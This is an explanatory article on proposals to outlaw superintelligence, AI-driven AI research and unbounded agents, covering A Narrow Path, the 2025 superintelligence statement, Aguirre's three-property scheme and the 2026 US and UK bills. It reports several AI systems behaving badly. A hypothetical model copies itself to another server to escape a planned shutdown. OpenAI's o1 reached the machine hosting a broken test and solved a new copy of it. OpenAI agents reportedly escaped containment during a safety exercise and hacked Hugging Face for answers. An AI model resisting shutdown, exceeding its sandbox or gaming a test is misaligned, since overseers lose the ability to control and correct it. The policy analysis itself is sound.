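# Prohibiting whole AI research directions: superintelligence, recursive self-improvement and unbounded agents

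## What does it mean to ban a line of AI research?

A ban on a line of AI research forbids an entire kind of work or system, whatever precautions researchers take. Most technology regulation leaves the work legal but sets conditions for it, such as tests, reports and inspections. Since 2024, some researchers, campaigners and legislators have argued that such conditions are not enough for some kinds of AI, mainly superintelligence, AI that improves AI, and agents whose abilities nobody can bound in advance. They want governments to outlaw this work altogether.

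### The vocabulary

Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, following the wording of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of October 2025. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a higher bar, requiring a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on a single problem. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system about as capable as a person across cognitive tasks.

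Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, which then do that work better still. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, not just a program rewriting its own code, as long as the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. It is unsettled how much of the work people can still do before the loop stops counting as recursive self-improvement. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes a working group of specialists who had to stop and ask each other this question. He notes that if AI only has to take over some steps and speed up the whole process, the loop already seems to be running.

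An agent is an AI system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight. For example, agents create files, take actions on the web and hand tasks to other agents, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans. An AI system is unbounded if nobody can reliably limit or predict its capabilities before building or running it.

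A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. California's legislature needed a definition a court could apply, so the law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a stand-in for capability. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model of 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, about 4% of that threshold.

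### Why anyone would want a ban

The reasoning for a ban starts from how developers make these systems. Engineers run an automated process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until a model scores well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers why the model did one thing or what it will do in an unfamiliar situation, so nobody knows how to give it a chosen goal, let alone control a system more capable than its makers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, add that the harm could be permanent, since a system able to disempower humanity might leave nobody able to undo the mistake. Testing may also come too late, because the hardest control problems are likely to appear only in systems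 that are already that powerful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports part of this argument in finding that even developers often cannot predict which capabilities a new model will have, and that test scores do not reliably predict risk in the world. But its contributors disagree about how severe the risks may become, and it recommends no policy. Scher and colleagues concede that a ban is not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, but they think superintelligence is an exception.

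### What exactly becomes illegal?

A legislator who accepts all that still has to define the offence, and "superintelligence research" is far too loose a term for a criminal statute. A ban can apply to an outcome (a superintelligent system exists), a property of a system (it can copy itself), an activity (using AI to design AI) or an input (compute above a threshold). In practice, these bans would soon cover different things, and a hypothetical laboratory helps to show where they differ.

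In January, staff at a hypothetical AI developer, Larkfield, train a general-purpose model, Wren, with 5 × 10^24 operations. In March they set Wren up as an agent and have it design the training method for a successor. In June a tester discovers that Wren copies itself to a second server when it learns of a planned shutdown. In September the staff train the successor, Heron, using Wren's method, which is so efficient that the run takes only 8 × 10^23 operations. In December they find that Heron beats the best human experts at every cognitive task anyone can think of. The following April they start selling access to it.

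An outcome ban would not apply to Larkfield until December, when the forbidden system is already running on its computers, unless a prosecutor could show that the staff had been aiming at superintelligence all along. If the fear is of a system that nobody can switch off, that is late to intervene. The date also depends on how the ban defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their 2026 bill in the US Congress, includes systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and under that definition Wren might have been illegal from the start. People who want to prevent superintelligence therefore usually want to ban precursors too, meaning capabilities or activities that may be harmless in themselves but could lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues, for instance, want to halt progress before anyone builds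 an AGI that could automate AI research.

A property ban applies to Wren in June, once the tester has seen it copy itself. The law has to define the property narrowly. Every AI system is software, and Genewein and colleagues observe that anyone can duplicate such a system perfectly, including its memory, so a law against systems that *can be copied* would outlaw all of them. It could instead ban systems that copy themselves without instruction. Sanders and Casar treat the ability to subvert shutdown commands in roughly this way, and would have a new federal agency supervise its removal. Under such a law, Larkfield's staff can retrain Wren until the behaviour stops, or until their tests no longer detect it, and then continue their work. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) worries instead about systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He thinks an AI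 that lacks any one of these could remain a tool under human control, and he wants developers to build more of those.

An activity ban would apply to Larkfield in March, before any dangerous system exists, which is its main appeal. Recursive self-improvement is the obvious candidate for such a ban. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study based on interviews, many decision makers already regard AI self-improvement as a red line, a limit whose crossing should trigger a big response from developers or governments. But the same wording would also cover much other work. Conitzer, with only an ordinary user's access, asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so from a single prompt with no real detail on how to proceed. When he asked it to improve the result, it tried all kinds of changes,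 apparently with some success, though the small model was still not very good. Because an AI had built and improved an AI, a plainly worded ban would apply to Conitzer, a professor acting out of curiosity, as well as to Larkfield.

An input ban avoids that kind of argument by limiting something inspectors can count. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Larkfield's January run is five times over the limit, and an inspector can establish this without judging what Wren can do. To make the counting possible, the proposal also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a specialised AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

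The September run produces by far the more dangerous model, but it falls under the limit, so Larkfield needs only approval. Wren's method is an extreme case of algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Genewein and colleagues conservatively put the ordinary pace at about threefold a year and cite a newer estimate of sixfold. At threefold, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would fit under a cap of 10^24 in a little over two years, and at sixfold, in about fifteen months. A fixed cap therefore becomes less restrictive over time, which is why Scher and colleagues pair theirs with research restrictions, which ban work on better methods and are separate from limits on chips or training runs.

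### Bans, moratoria, pauses and licences

A rule's duration and exceptions are separate choices from what it forbids. A category ban makes no exception for developers who take precautions. Even if Larkfield offered to run Heron in a sealed facility with an inspector at every door, the ban would still apply. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence in this way, and permanently, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

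A moratorium is a ban that is set to end on a given date or once certain conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute's statement uses the word "prohibition", but it describes a moratorium that would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Scher and colleagues also want a halt until the work is safe, which they think could take decades.

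The conditions for lifting a moratorium are hard to write. The working group that Conitzer joined met in October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement could go ahead. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes. Conitzer does not think the space-probe entry was a joke, and he explains the range by saying that the members had quite different scenarios in mind. If specialists disagree that much, a conditional moratorium might in practice last about as long as a permanent ban.

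A general pause is broader than either because it stops all advanced AI development, including projects that have nothing to do with superintelligence, usually to allow time for something else. The Sanders and Casar bill also includes a general pause, which would stop work on advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules. Under such a pause, Larkfield could not have trained a frontier model in January, even one meant only for translating contracts.

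Under licensing, the work is illegal without permission, which a regulator grants to applicants who meet a standard. Larkfield would file its papers before January and might well be approved. Licensing is good enough only if regulators can tell a safe application from an unsafe one. Scher and colleagues reject it as the main safeguard because nobody, regulators included, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. They do accept it for smaller runs, since their rules for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations amount to a licensing scheme, although they don't call it one.

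A ban on deployment alone depends on what "deploy" means. In the California law it means making a frontier model available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If a legislature banned deployment on that definition, Larkfield would do nothing illegal until April. Wren could design Heron and copy itself from server to server in the meantime, because all of it happens in-house. For somebody worried about harmful products this may be the right place for the line. For somebody worried about a runaway research loop it misses nearly everything. (California's law does not ban any model. It obliges frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release one, and the largest of them must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.)

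### Where the idea came from

The idea that machines might design better machines long predates any campaign to forbid it. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), predicting an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He held that human survival depended on building such a machine early. The computer scientist Bill Joy instead argued in Wired (2000) for "relinquishment" of the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, by which he meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. Joy also recognized that relinquishment is harder to verify when forbidden work is hard to distinguish from legitimate work.

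In 2023 an open letter asked for a pause to let safety research catch up. The pause was to last six months, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Later proposals asked for much more. ControlAI, a campaign group, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024 and then drafted bills for Britain and the United States, according to its *The Direct Institutional Plan*. People who agree on little else signed the statement of October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon among the signatories, who now number more than 71,000. Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty that November. In 2026 the idea reached legislators in London and Washington, where Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. Cappelletti thought the bill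 unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

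## What do A Narrow Path and the 2025 superintelligence statement ask for?

*A Narrow Path* and the *Statement on Superintelligence* both call for governments to forbid superintelligence and leave most other AI legal. *A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI published in October 2024, is a plan with licences, agencies and numerical limits. The statement, which the Future of Life Institute released a year later, is a single sentence of thirty words. Readers could argue with the plan rule by rule, but the statement gives them little to argue with, which helps to explain how it collected so many signatures.

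*A Narrow Path* assumes that AI poses a risk of human extinction and proposes a three-phase plan to deal with that risk for at least 20 years. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries would immediately adopt national laws and institutions to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions so that the laws survive rivalry between states and cheating by rogue groups. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists learn to measure and predict machine intelligence and to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

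Andrea Miotti, who founded and directs ControlAI, explained the choice of 20 years in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He said a definite number makes planners check whether their measures, if all in place, would really hold that long. He also said governments are slow, and he wanted to leave time for new institutions and a new science. *A Narrow Path* estimated that superintelligence might arrive in three to fifteen years. Miotti expected that during the 20 years, AI short of superintelligence would still automate most labour and transform schools and workplaces.

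### The four prohibitions

Phase 0 contains four prohibitions. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief for governments, words them roughly like this:

- AI systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems, particularly ones that humans did not write directly.
- AI systems must not be able to escape the environment their developers assign to them.
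- Nobody should develop or deploy an unbounded AI, which here means one without a safety case, a robust argument that the AI won't use any capability of concern.

The purpose of the whole plan is to prevent superintelligence, and the other three rules ban its precursors. But ControlAI has used more than one definition of superintelligence. The brief's wording would cover a machine only slightly better than people at general tasks. ControlAI's later campaign plan describes superintelligence as more intelligent than all of humanity combined, a far higher bar, and asks for a ban on its *deliberate* development. Heron, Larkfield's second model, is illegal under the brief's wording. Under the campaign's wording, Larkfield's lawyers could argue that Heron is more intelligent than any one person but not than all of humanity combined, and that nobody built it deliberately.

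The rule against AIs improving AIs protects all the other limits. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that any safeguard becomes easy to get round once AI systems can redesign themselves or each other at machine speed. Programmers routinely use software to improve software, so to avoid banning that work, ControlAI coined the term "found system" for an AI that, like ChatGPT, is produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by a person. The rule targets found systems that improve other found systems. People could still improve AI, and handwritten code could still optimise other handwritten code.

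Miotti would count it as a clear violation if GPT-4 gave considerable help with developing GPT-5. Engineers could still have an AI transcribe their meetings about GPT-5, and chip companies could still design chips with AI. He would leave the cases in between to the courts, such as an OpenAI researcher asking a language model for some of the code. In the comments below *A Narrow Path*, one reader predicted that the rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The plan's team replied that their definition covers only a very small share of AI activity, and another reader answered that it seems to include nearly every useful AI today. Both could be right, because most people who use a found system don't use it to build another one. AI developers do, and Miotti noted in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic were already speeding up their engineers with their own models. The more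 work these companies hand over to their models, the more the rule would slow them down.

A system that can leave its environment also defeats the other safeguards. Miotti's example came from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model in September 2024. The testers gave o1 a broken hacking exercise. The model gained access to the machine that hosted the exercise, started a new copy of the exercise and solved that instead. It never left the server, and Miotti conceded that people dispute whether this counts as breaking out. He wants outside inspectors to settle such questions, and a company that finds the ability in its system would have to remove it, constrain it or give up the system. The brief would also let a regulator forbid an AI from using outside systems even when the developer has authorised the access, which could affect many ordinary agents.

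Miotti explains the rule on unbounded AI by comparing AI with bridges. An engineer calculates how many cars a bridge can carry before anyone builds it, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, sometimes up to a year later. Narrow systems are easy to bound. If developers train an image model only on cancer scans, they can be fairly confident that it won't hack anything, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, outputs only protein structures. Miotti thinks developers could bound a general system too, for example by showing that a model cannot discuss chemistry because its training data contained none and it did not work the subject out from the rest.

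He also says that nobody has yet bounded a general system, so a strict reading of the rule might forbid every general-purpose model on the market. The brief's wording is looser because it concerns what an AI *will* do. A model that could explain how to make nerve gas but reliably refuses to might pass. This part of the plan is not a pure category ban, because a developer with a good enough argument may go ahead.

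Together, the prohibitions are meant to close every route to superintelligence. A company might pursue it by training larger and larger models. The ban on superintelligence makes that goal illegal, and the licensing system gives a regulator a chance to stop the training run. A company might instead keep its models small and have them do the research, as Larkfield did in March when Wren designed Heron's training method. This breaks the rule against AIs improving AIs. An AI might also escape its developers' control and continue elsewhere, so Wren's copying of itself in June counts as a breakout. Finally, a developer might create superintelligence by accident, which the rule on unbounded AI is meant to prevent. Larkfield could not have said in January what Wren would be able to do, so under that rule it should not have trained Wren at all.

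### Licences and a treaty

The prohibitions apply to models of any size, but the licences are mainly for large ones. ControlAI would require a training licence for runs above 10^25 operations, and applicants would have to submit plans for managing the risks, including shutdown procedures. A data centre would need a compute licence if it can perform more than 10^17 operations per second, which is about what a hundred H100 chips do at full speed. Its operator would have to track the hardware and check customers' identities. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need a third licence, with automatic approval if they add no significant capability. If a developer breaks the prohibitions, a regulator could revoke its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges.

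Under the two compute thresholds, a data centre just small enough to need no licence would take 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, of uninterrupted work to finish a run of 10^25 operations. Miotti also wants to cap the total computing power of each data centre. He justifies the cap by analogy with nuclear "breakout time", the time a cheating state would need to make a bomb. A company trying to break the limits would have to smuggle in more chips, and even then it would need years to complete the forbidden run.

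Neither Wren nor Heron was trained with enough compute to need a training licence. Miotti accepts that compute thresholds leave this gap, so the plan includes a second trigger. If an AI outperforms human remote workers at their jobs, regulators would treat it as though it had crossed the compute threshold, however little compute it used. Heron would activate this trigger as soon as anyone tested it.

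ControlAI submitted almost the same list to the Trump administration in March 2025. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) proposed turning the US AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator. It said that "narrow" or "tool" AI was safe to build and useful for cancer research, economic growth and national security, but it argued against building AGI, which ControlAI thought could be two to four years away. ControlAI was concerned that companies would hand AI research over to such systems and nobody would then control what came next.

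National rules may not last if rivals ignore them, so Phase 1 adds a treaty. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor stocks of computing power and check that member states enforce the prohibitions. A joint laboratory, GUARD (Global Unit for AI Research and Development), would do research too risky for private companies. It would share the results with member countries once it had shown they were safe, which is meant to give countries a reason to join. Gus Docker, the podcast's host, asked why a country like Nigeria should expect to receive much, since many of GUARD's discoveries could also serve as weapons. Miotti agreed that this would remain a problem and said that GUARD might release some results only to governments.

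Docker also raised the objection that an institution able to stop everyone on Earth from building something has too much power. Miotti answered that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard either, and most people are glad of it. His better argument is that if dangerous AI spreads first, governments will need much more intrusive surveillance to contain it later, so early limits on a few large data centres would protect privacy. This argument will only persuade people who already think governments would have to contain the technology eventually.

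### What the statement says, and what it omits

The statement includes none of these mechanisms. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", "not lifted before" there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

The 2025 statement's ban covers development, so a company could not build superintelligence and keep it in-house. Ending the ban would require the support of both scientists and the public, and the phrase "not lifted before" means a government could keep it in place even after both conditions had been met. The ban appears not to cover AGI that does not significantly outperform people. That threshold comes from the definition of superintelligence in an introductory paragraph about what AI companies are trying to build, which Zvi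 Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reprints in full.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories soon after the launch and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, the two most-cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and right.

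The statement could probably attract such a broad coalition because the sentence itself does not define superintelligence, specify who would enforce the ban or set any dates. Steve Bannon and the Duchess of Sussex can both sign a call for a prohibition, but they would be much less likely to agree on which agency should run it. According to its introduction, the "succinct" statement is meant to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

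Critics thought the statement was too vague to be useful. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that nobody could turn it into policy. No court could apply its thirty words, but a statement of purpose does not need to be as precise as a bill, and others have since tried to supply the details, including Scher and colleagues in their draft treaty a month later. The vagueness also means that the signatories may not all want the same thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said that it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On that reading it comes close to licensing, although the text says "prohibition". Other signatories may want a criminal law, and the number of signatures does not show how many people hold each view.

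The Future of Life Institute published a poll at about the same time. According to its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted the sample to represent the country. In the poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported the status quo, a figure Mowshowitz also reported. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that about three quarters wanted strong regulation, similar to the oversight of medicines.

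The gap of 59 points is too large to be sampling error, since the margin of error is 2.2 points. The wording matters more, because the 64% includes both people who would welcome superhuman AI once it is safe and people who never want it, and it is easy to agree that a technology should be proven safe first. Oversight of medicines is a form of licensing, since companies may sell a drug once a regulator approves it. The poll is good evidence that Americans dislike the present course, but much weaker evidence that they want a category ban.

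### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and the Future of Life Institute's executive director, proposed a more specific target seven months before the statement. He thinks "human-level AI" is a poor definition of AGI because it doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities. He instead defines AGI as the combination that worries him, of autonomy (acting independently), generality (doing many kinds of things) and intelligence (doing them well). He wants to prevent the development of both superintelligence and systems that are high in all three properties.

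*Keep the Future Human* treats systems with only one of the properties as the least worrying. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is highly capable within one game. Having two of the properties makes a system more useful and riskier. A self-driving car is autonomous and good at driving but can do little else. The paper would keep such systems legal but calls for major efforts to manage them, and it also warns that calling something a tool does not make it safe.

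All three properties come in degrees, so somebody has to decide how much counts as "high". Aguirre bases his hard limits on compute, which is easier to measure. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* gives an example with a cap of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. The limit on running matters because a model can often do better work if it spends more compute on each answer. The US government would first tell American companies, and foreign ones that do business in America or use American-made chips, to stop any training run above the cap. It would urge other countries to do the same and warn that it might lift its own pause if they refused. Licensing would follow within about a year. Chips could help with enforcement by allowing only a set amount of computing before they need new permission, so a regulator could turn a model off by withholding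 that permission.

These limits are looser than those in the other proposals. The training cap is a hundred times ControlAI's licensing threshold and a thousand times the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. It would have allowed Larkfield to train both models, even though Heron is general and intelligent and would need only some autonomy to become what Aguirre wants to prevent. A compute cap could also block a huge model with no autonomy. The three properties therefore describe what he fears more accurately than the cap does.

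Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets no end date. It would let people go further if they have strong safety guarantees and have first held a meaningful global dialogue. These conditions are close to the two in the statement.

| Proposal | What it forbids | For how long | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* (ControlAI, 2024) | Superintelligence, AIs improving AIs, AIs able to break out, unbounded AIs | At least 20 years | Narrow AI, and large general models that have a licence and a safety case |
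| *Statement on Superintelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) | Development of superintelligence | At least until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | All AI short of superintelligence |
| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) | Systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence; training and running above compute caps | No fixed term; people may reopen the question with safety guarantees and a global dialogue | Systems with one or two of the properties, within the compute caps |

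## What would the 2026 bills in Washington and London do?

In September 2026, legislators turned three such proposals into bills. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Ro Khanna, a House Democrat from California, announced a bill to ban self-improving models until a federal agency allows them. In London, Alex Sobel, a backbench MP from the governing Labour Party, introduced a ban drafted by ControlAI. None is likely to become law soon, but they specify details that the campaigners' plans mostly left open, such as who could go to prison and for how long.

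### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, after a summer of accidents. In the best-known one, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The announcement also quotes past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outgrew their safeguards, and the sponsors present the bill as a way to make the companies keep those promises.

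The ban would apply to any person or entity, including universities and lone programmers as well as frontier developers. It covers development and deployment and has no end date. The sponsors' early summary counted systems that only match human performance as superintelligent, but the text they introduced on 23 September counts only systems that outperform people in most domains or are able to destroy or disempower humanity, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*.

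Accounts of the bill differ on what happens to systems that fall short of this but show warning signs. Casar told reporters that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or help design biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). One of these characteristics is a system's ability to modify its own functions, which Stan describes only as a warning sign for regulators to monitor. According to the sponsors' summary, regulators would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. These accounts are compatible if such a system is illegal only until its developer fixes it, but that would affect developers very differently from an outright ban.

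The pause is easier to apply. It would start immediately and stop work on systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train. That is ControlAI's threshold for a training licence and a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier developer. Larkfield could have trained both Wren and Heron during the pause, since each took fewer than 10^25 operations. Larkfield would then have broken the permanent ban in December, when Heron turned out to beat the best human experts.

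The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it sooner by quickly appointing people who would write lenient rules.

After the pause, companies would need a charter, in effect a licence, from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

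The department would be cabinet-level and take advice from a board of independent experts. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Anyone who tried to violate or circumvent the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company.

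The bill would also make it American policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The domestic pause would begin at once, whatever China did, so that objection still applies.

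### The Human Control Over AI Act

Khanna's plan has a narrower ban and more detail about daily supervision. It would ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity, according to Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*. A developer could therefore get permission to run a self-improvement loop, which the Sanders and Casar bill would never allow if the result was superintelligence.

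The agency would concentrate on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would license training and deployment, so a company could not avoid scrutiny by keeping a model in-house. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. The agency would also regulate the advanced chips the laboratories use and set standards for kill switches and for air gaps, which physically separate a computer from the internet. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before they released a model, so insurers would have a reason to check the risks too.

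Khanna's criminal penalties would extend to employees who disable safeguards, logging or containment, or who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. This could include an engineer who switches off logging to speed up a training run, even if nothing dangerous follows. Deploying an AI model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity.

Khanna said he based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including Model Evaluation and Threat Research, which tests what AI models can do, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute rejects licensing as the main safeguard in its draft treaty, so the bill is much milder than what at least one of the groups he consulted wants. By 29 September he had shared a summary with CNBC but had not introduced the bill.

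### The odds in Congress

Neither American bill has much chance in the current Republican-controlled Congress, and there is little time left. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

Even if Congress passed either bill, President Trump could veto it. In the week that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that America was well ahead of China. He seems very unlikely to sign a law that forbids anyone to build superintelligence.

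Even some people who worry about superintelligence have not fully supported the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. On the day the sponsors announced their bill, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards institute publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, according to the news site Common Dreams. That bill is easier to pass because it would place a much lighter burden on companies and has sponsors from both parties.

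The ban has some support inside the industry. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who endorsed the bill. Scholz thinks the most likely outcome of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not join their employees in endorsing the bill.

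The sponsors may not expect the ban to pass soon. Progressives in Congress want Democratic presidential candidates to take it up, and Sanders said candidates have "got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Even without the votes to pass, a bill can help by giving candidates a specific proposal to support or oppose in 2028.

### The British bill

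ControlAI published its own draft of the British law before Sobel introduced his bill. A May 2026 version, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 sections and is much more detailed than the public summaries of the American bills. Parliament's version may differ from ControlAI's draft.

The draft would make it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally, or to act with reckless disregard for the risk of developing it. It defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or getting round the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Few developers would admit to intending to build such a system, so prosecutors would probably charge recklessness more often. They would have to show that the risk was substantial, and that the developer either failed to consider it or went ahead when a reasonable person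 with the same expertise would have stopped.

Two rules would help the prosecution. If the work had materially improved an AI's ability to do certain dangerous things, such as hacking or manipulating people, the court would presume that the risk was substantial. If the developer had ignored precautions set by the Home Secretary, in a way connected with the risk, that alone would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. Someone accused of intentionally developing superintelligence could not plead that the research was meant to do good or that it followed a voluntary safety code.

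Automating AI research would be a separate crime with the same penalties. If Larkfield were British, its staff would probably have committed this offence in March, when they had Wren design Heron's training method, unless they had approved each material stage in advance. They would not need to have built anything dangerous by then. Selling access to Heron the following April could also be an offence, because the draft bans deploying and operating superintelligence as well as developing it.

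The maximum sentence for an individual would be life in prison. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a further fine of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. If Larkfield had a turnover of £400 million a year, that would mean up to £40 million, plus up to about £55,000 a day. The court would also have to order the destruction of the models, data, code and hardware involved, apart from anything needed as evidence. For a small company, losing its computers and only products could easily do more damage than the fine.

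Junior staff could also be convicted, because the draft treats anyone partly responsible for a company's offence as having committed it. To escape conviction, an engineer would have to show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known that they were, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A court would consider seniority only when sentencing. The draft softens this by requiring the Home Secretary to protect whistleblowers and set up a self-reporting scheme for accidents, which would give a team that came across something dangerous by accident a reason to report it.

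Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary would enforce the law without a new department and could delegate the work to another public body. Inspectors could enter business premises and test AI systems without letting the company watch. If a system's dangerous skills approached a level that threatened national security, the Home Secretary could order the developer to stop using the system for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no rule. The Home Secretary could also renew the order. This power might have stopped work at Larkfield in June, after Wren copied itself to a second server. The largest suppliers of computing power would have to record who their customers were, how much they used and, as far as the supplier knew, what for.

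The draft has no end date, although ControlAI's earlier plan proposed only 20 years. It also omits that plan's training licences and fixed compute thresholds. The Home Secretary would instead write the required precautions and review the reasoning behind them at least every six months. This makes the rules easier to update, but developers cannot tell from the draft exactly what they would have to do. Some of the drafting is also unfinished. For example, section 20 sets the fine for an offence under section 13(7), but that subsection contains no offence and only sets out when the Home Secretary must review an assessment.

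The draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and convene at least two ministerial meetings a year about it. Unlike a treaty, the draft covers only activities in Britain, so a company that built superintelligence wholly in Texas would commit no offence.

### What happened in Parliament

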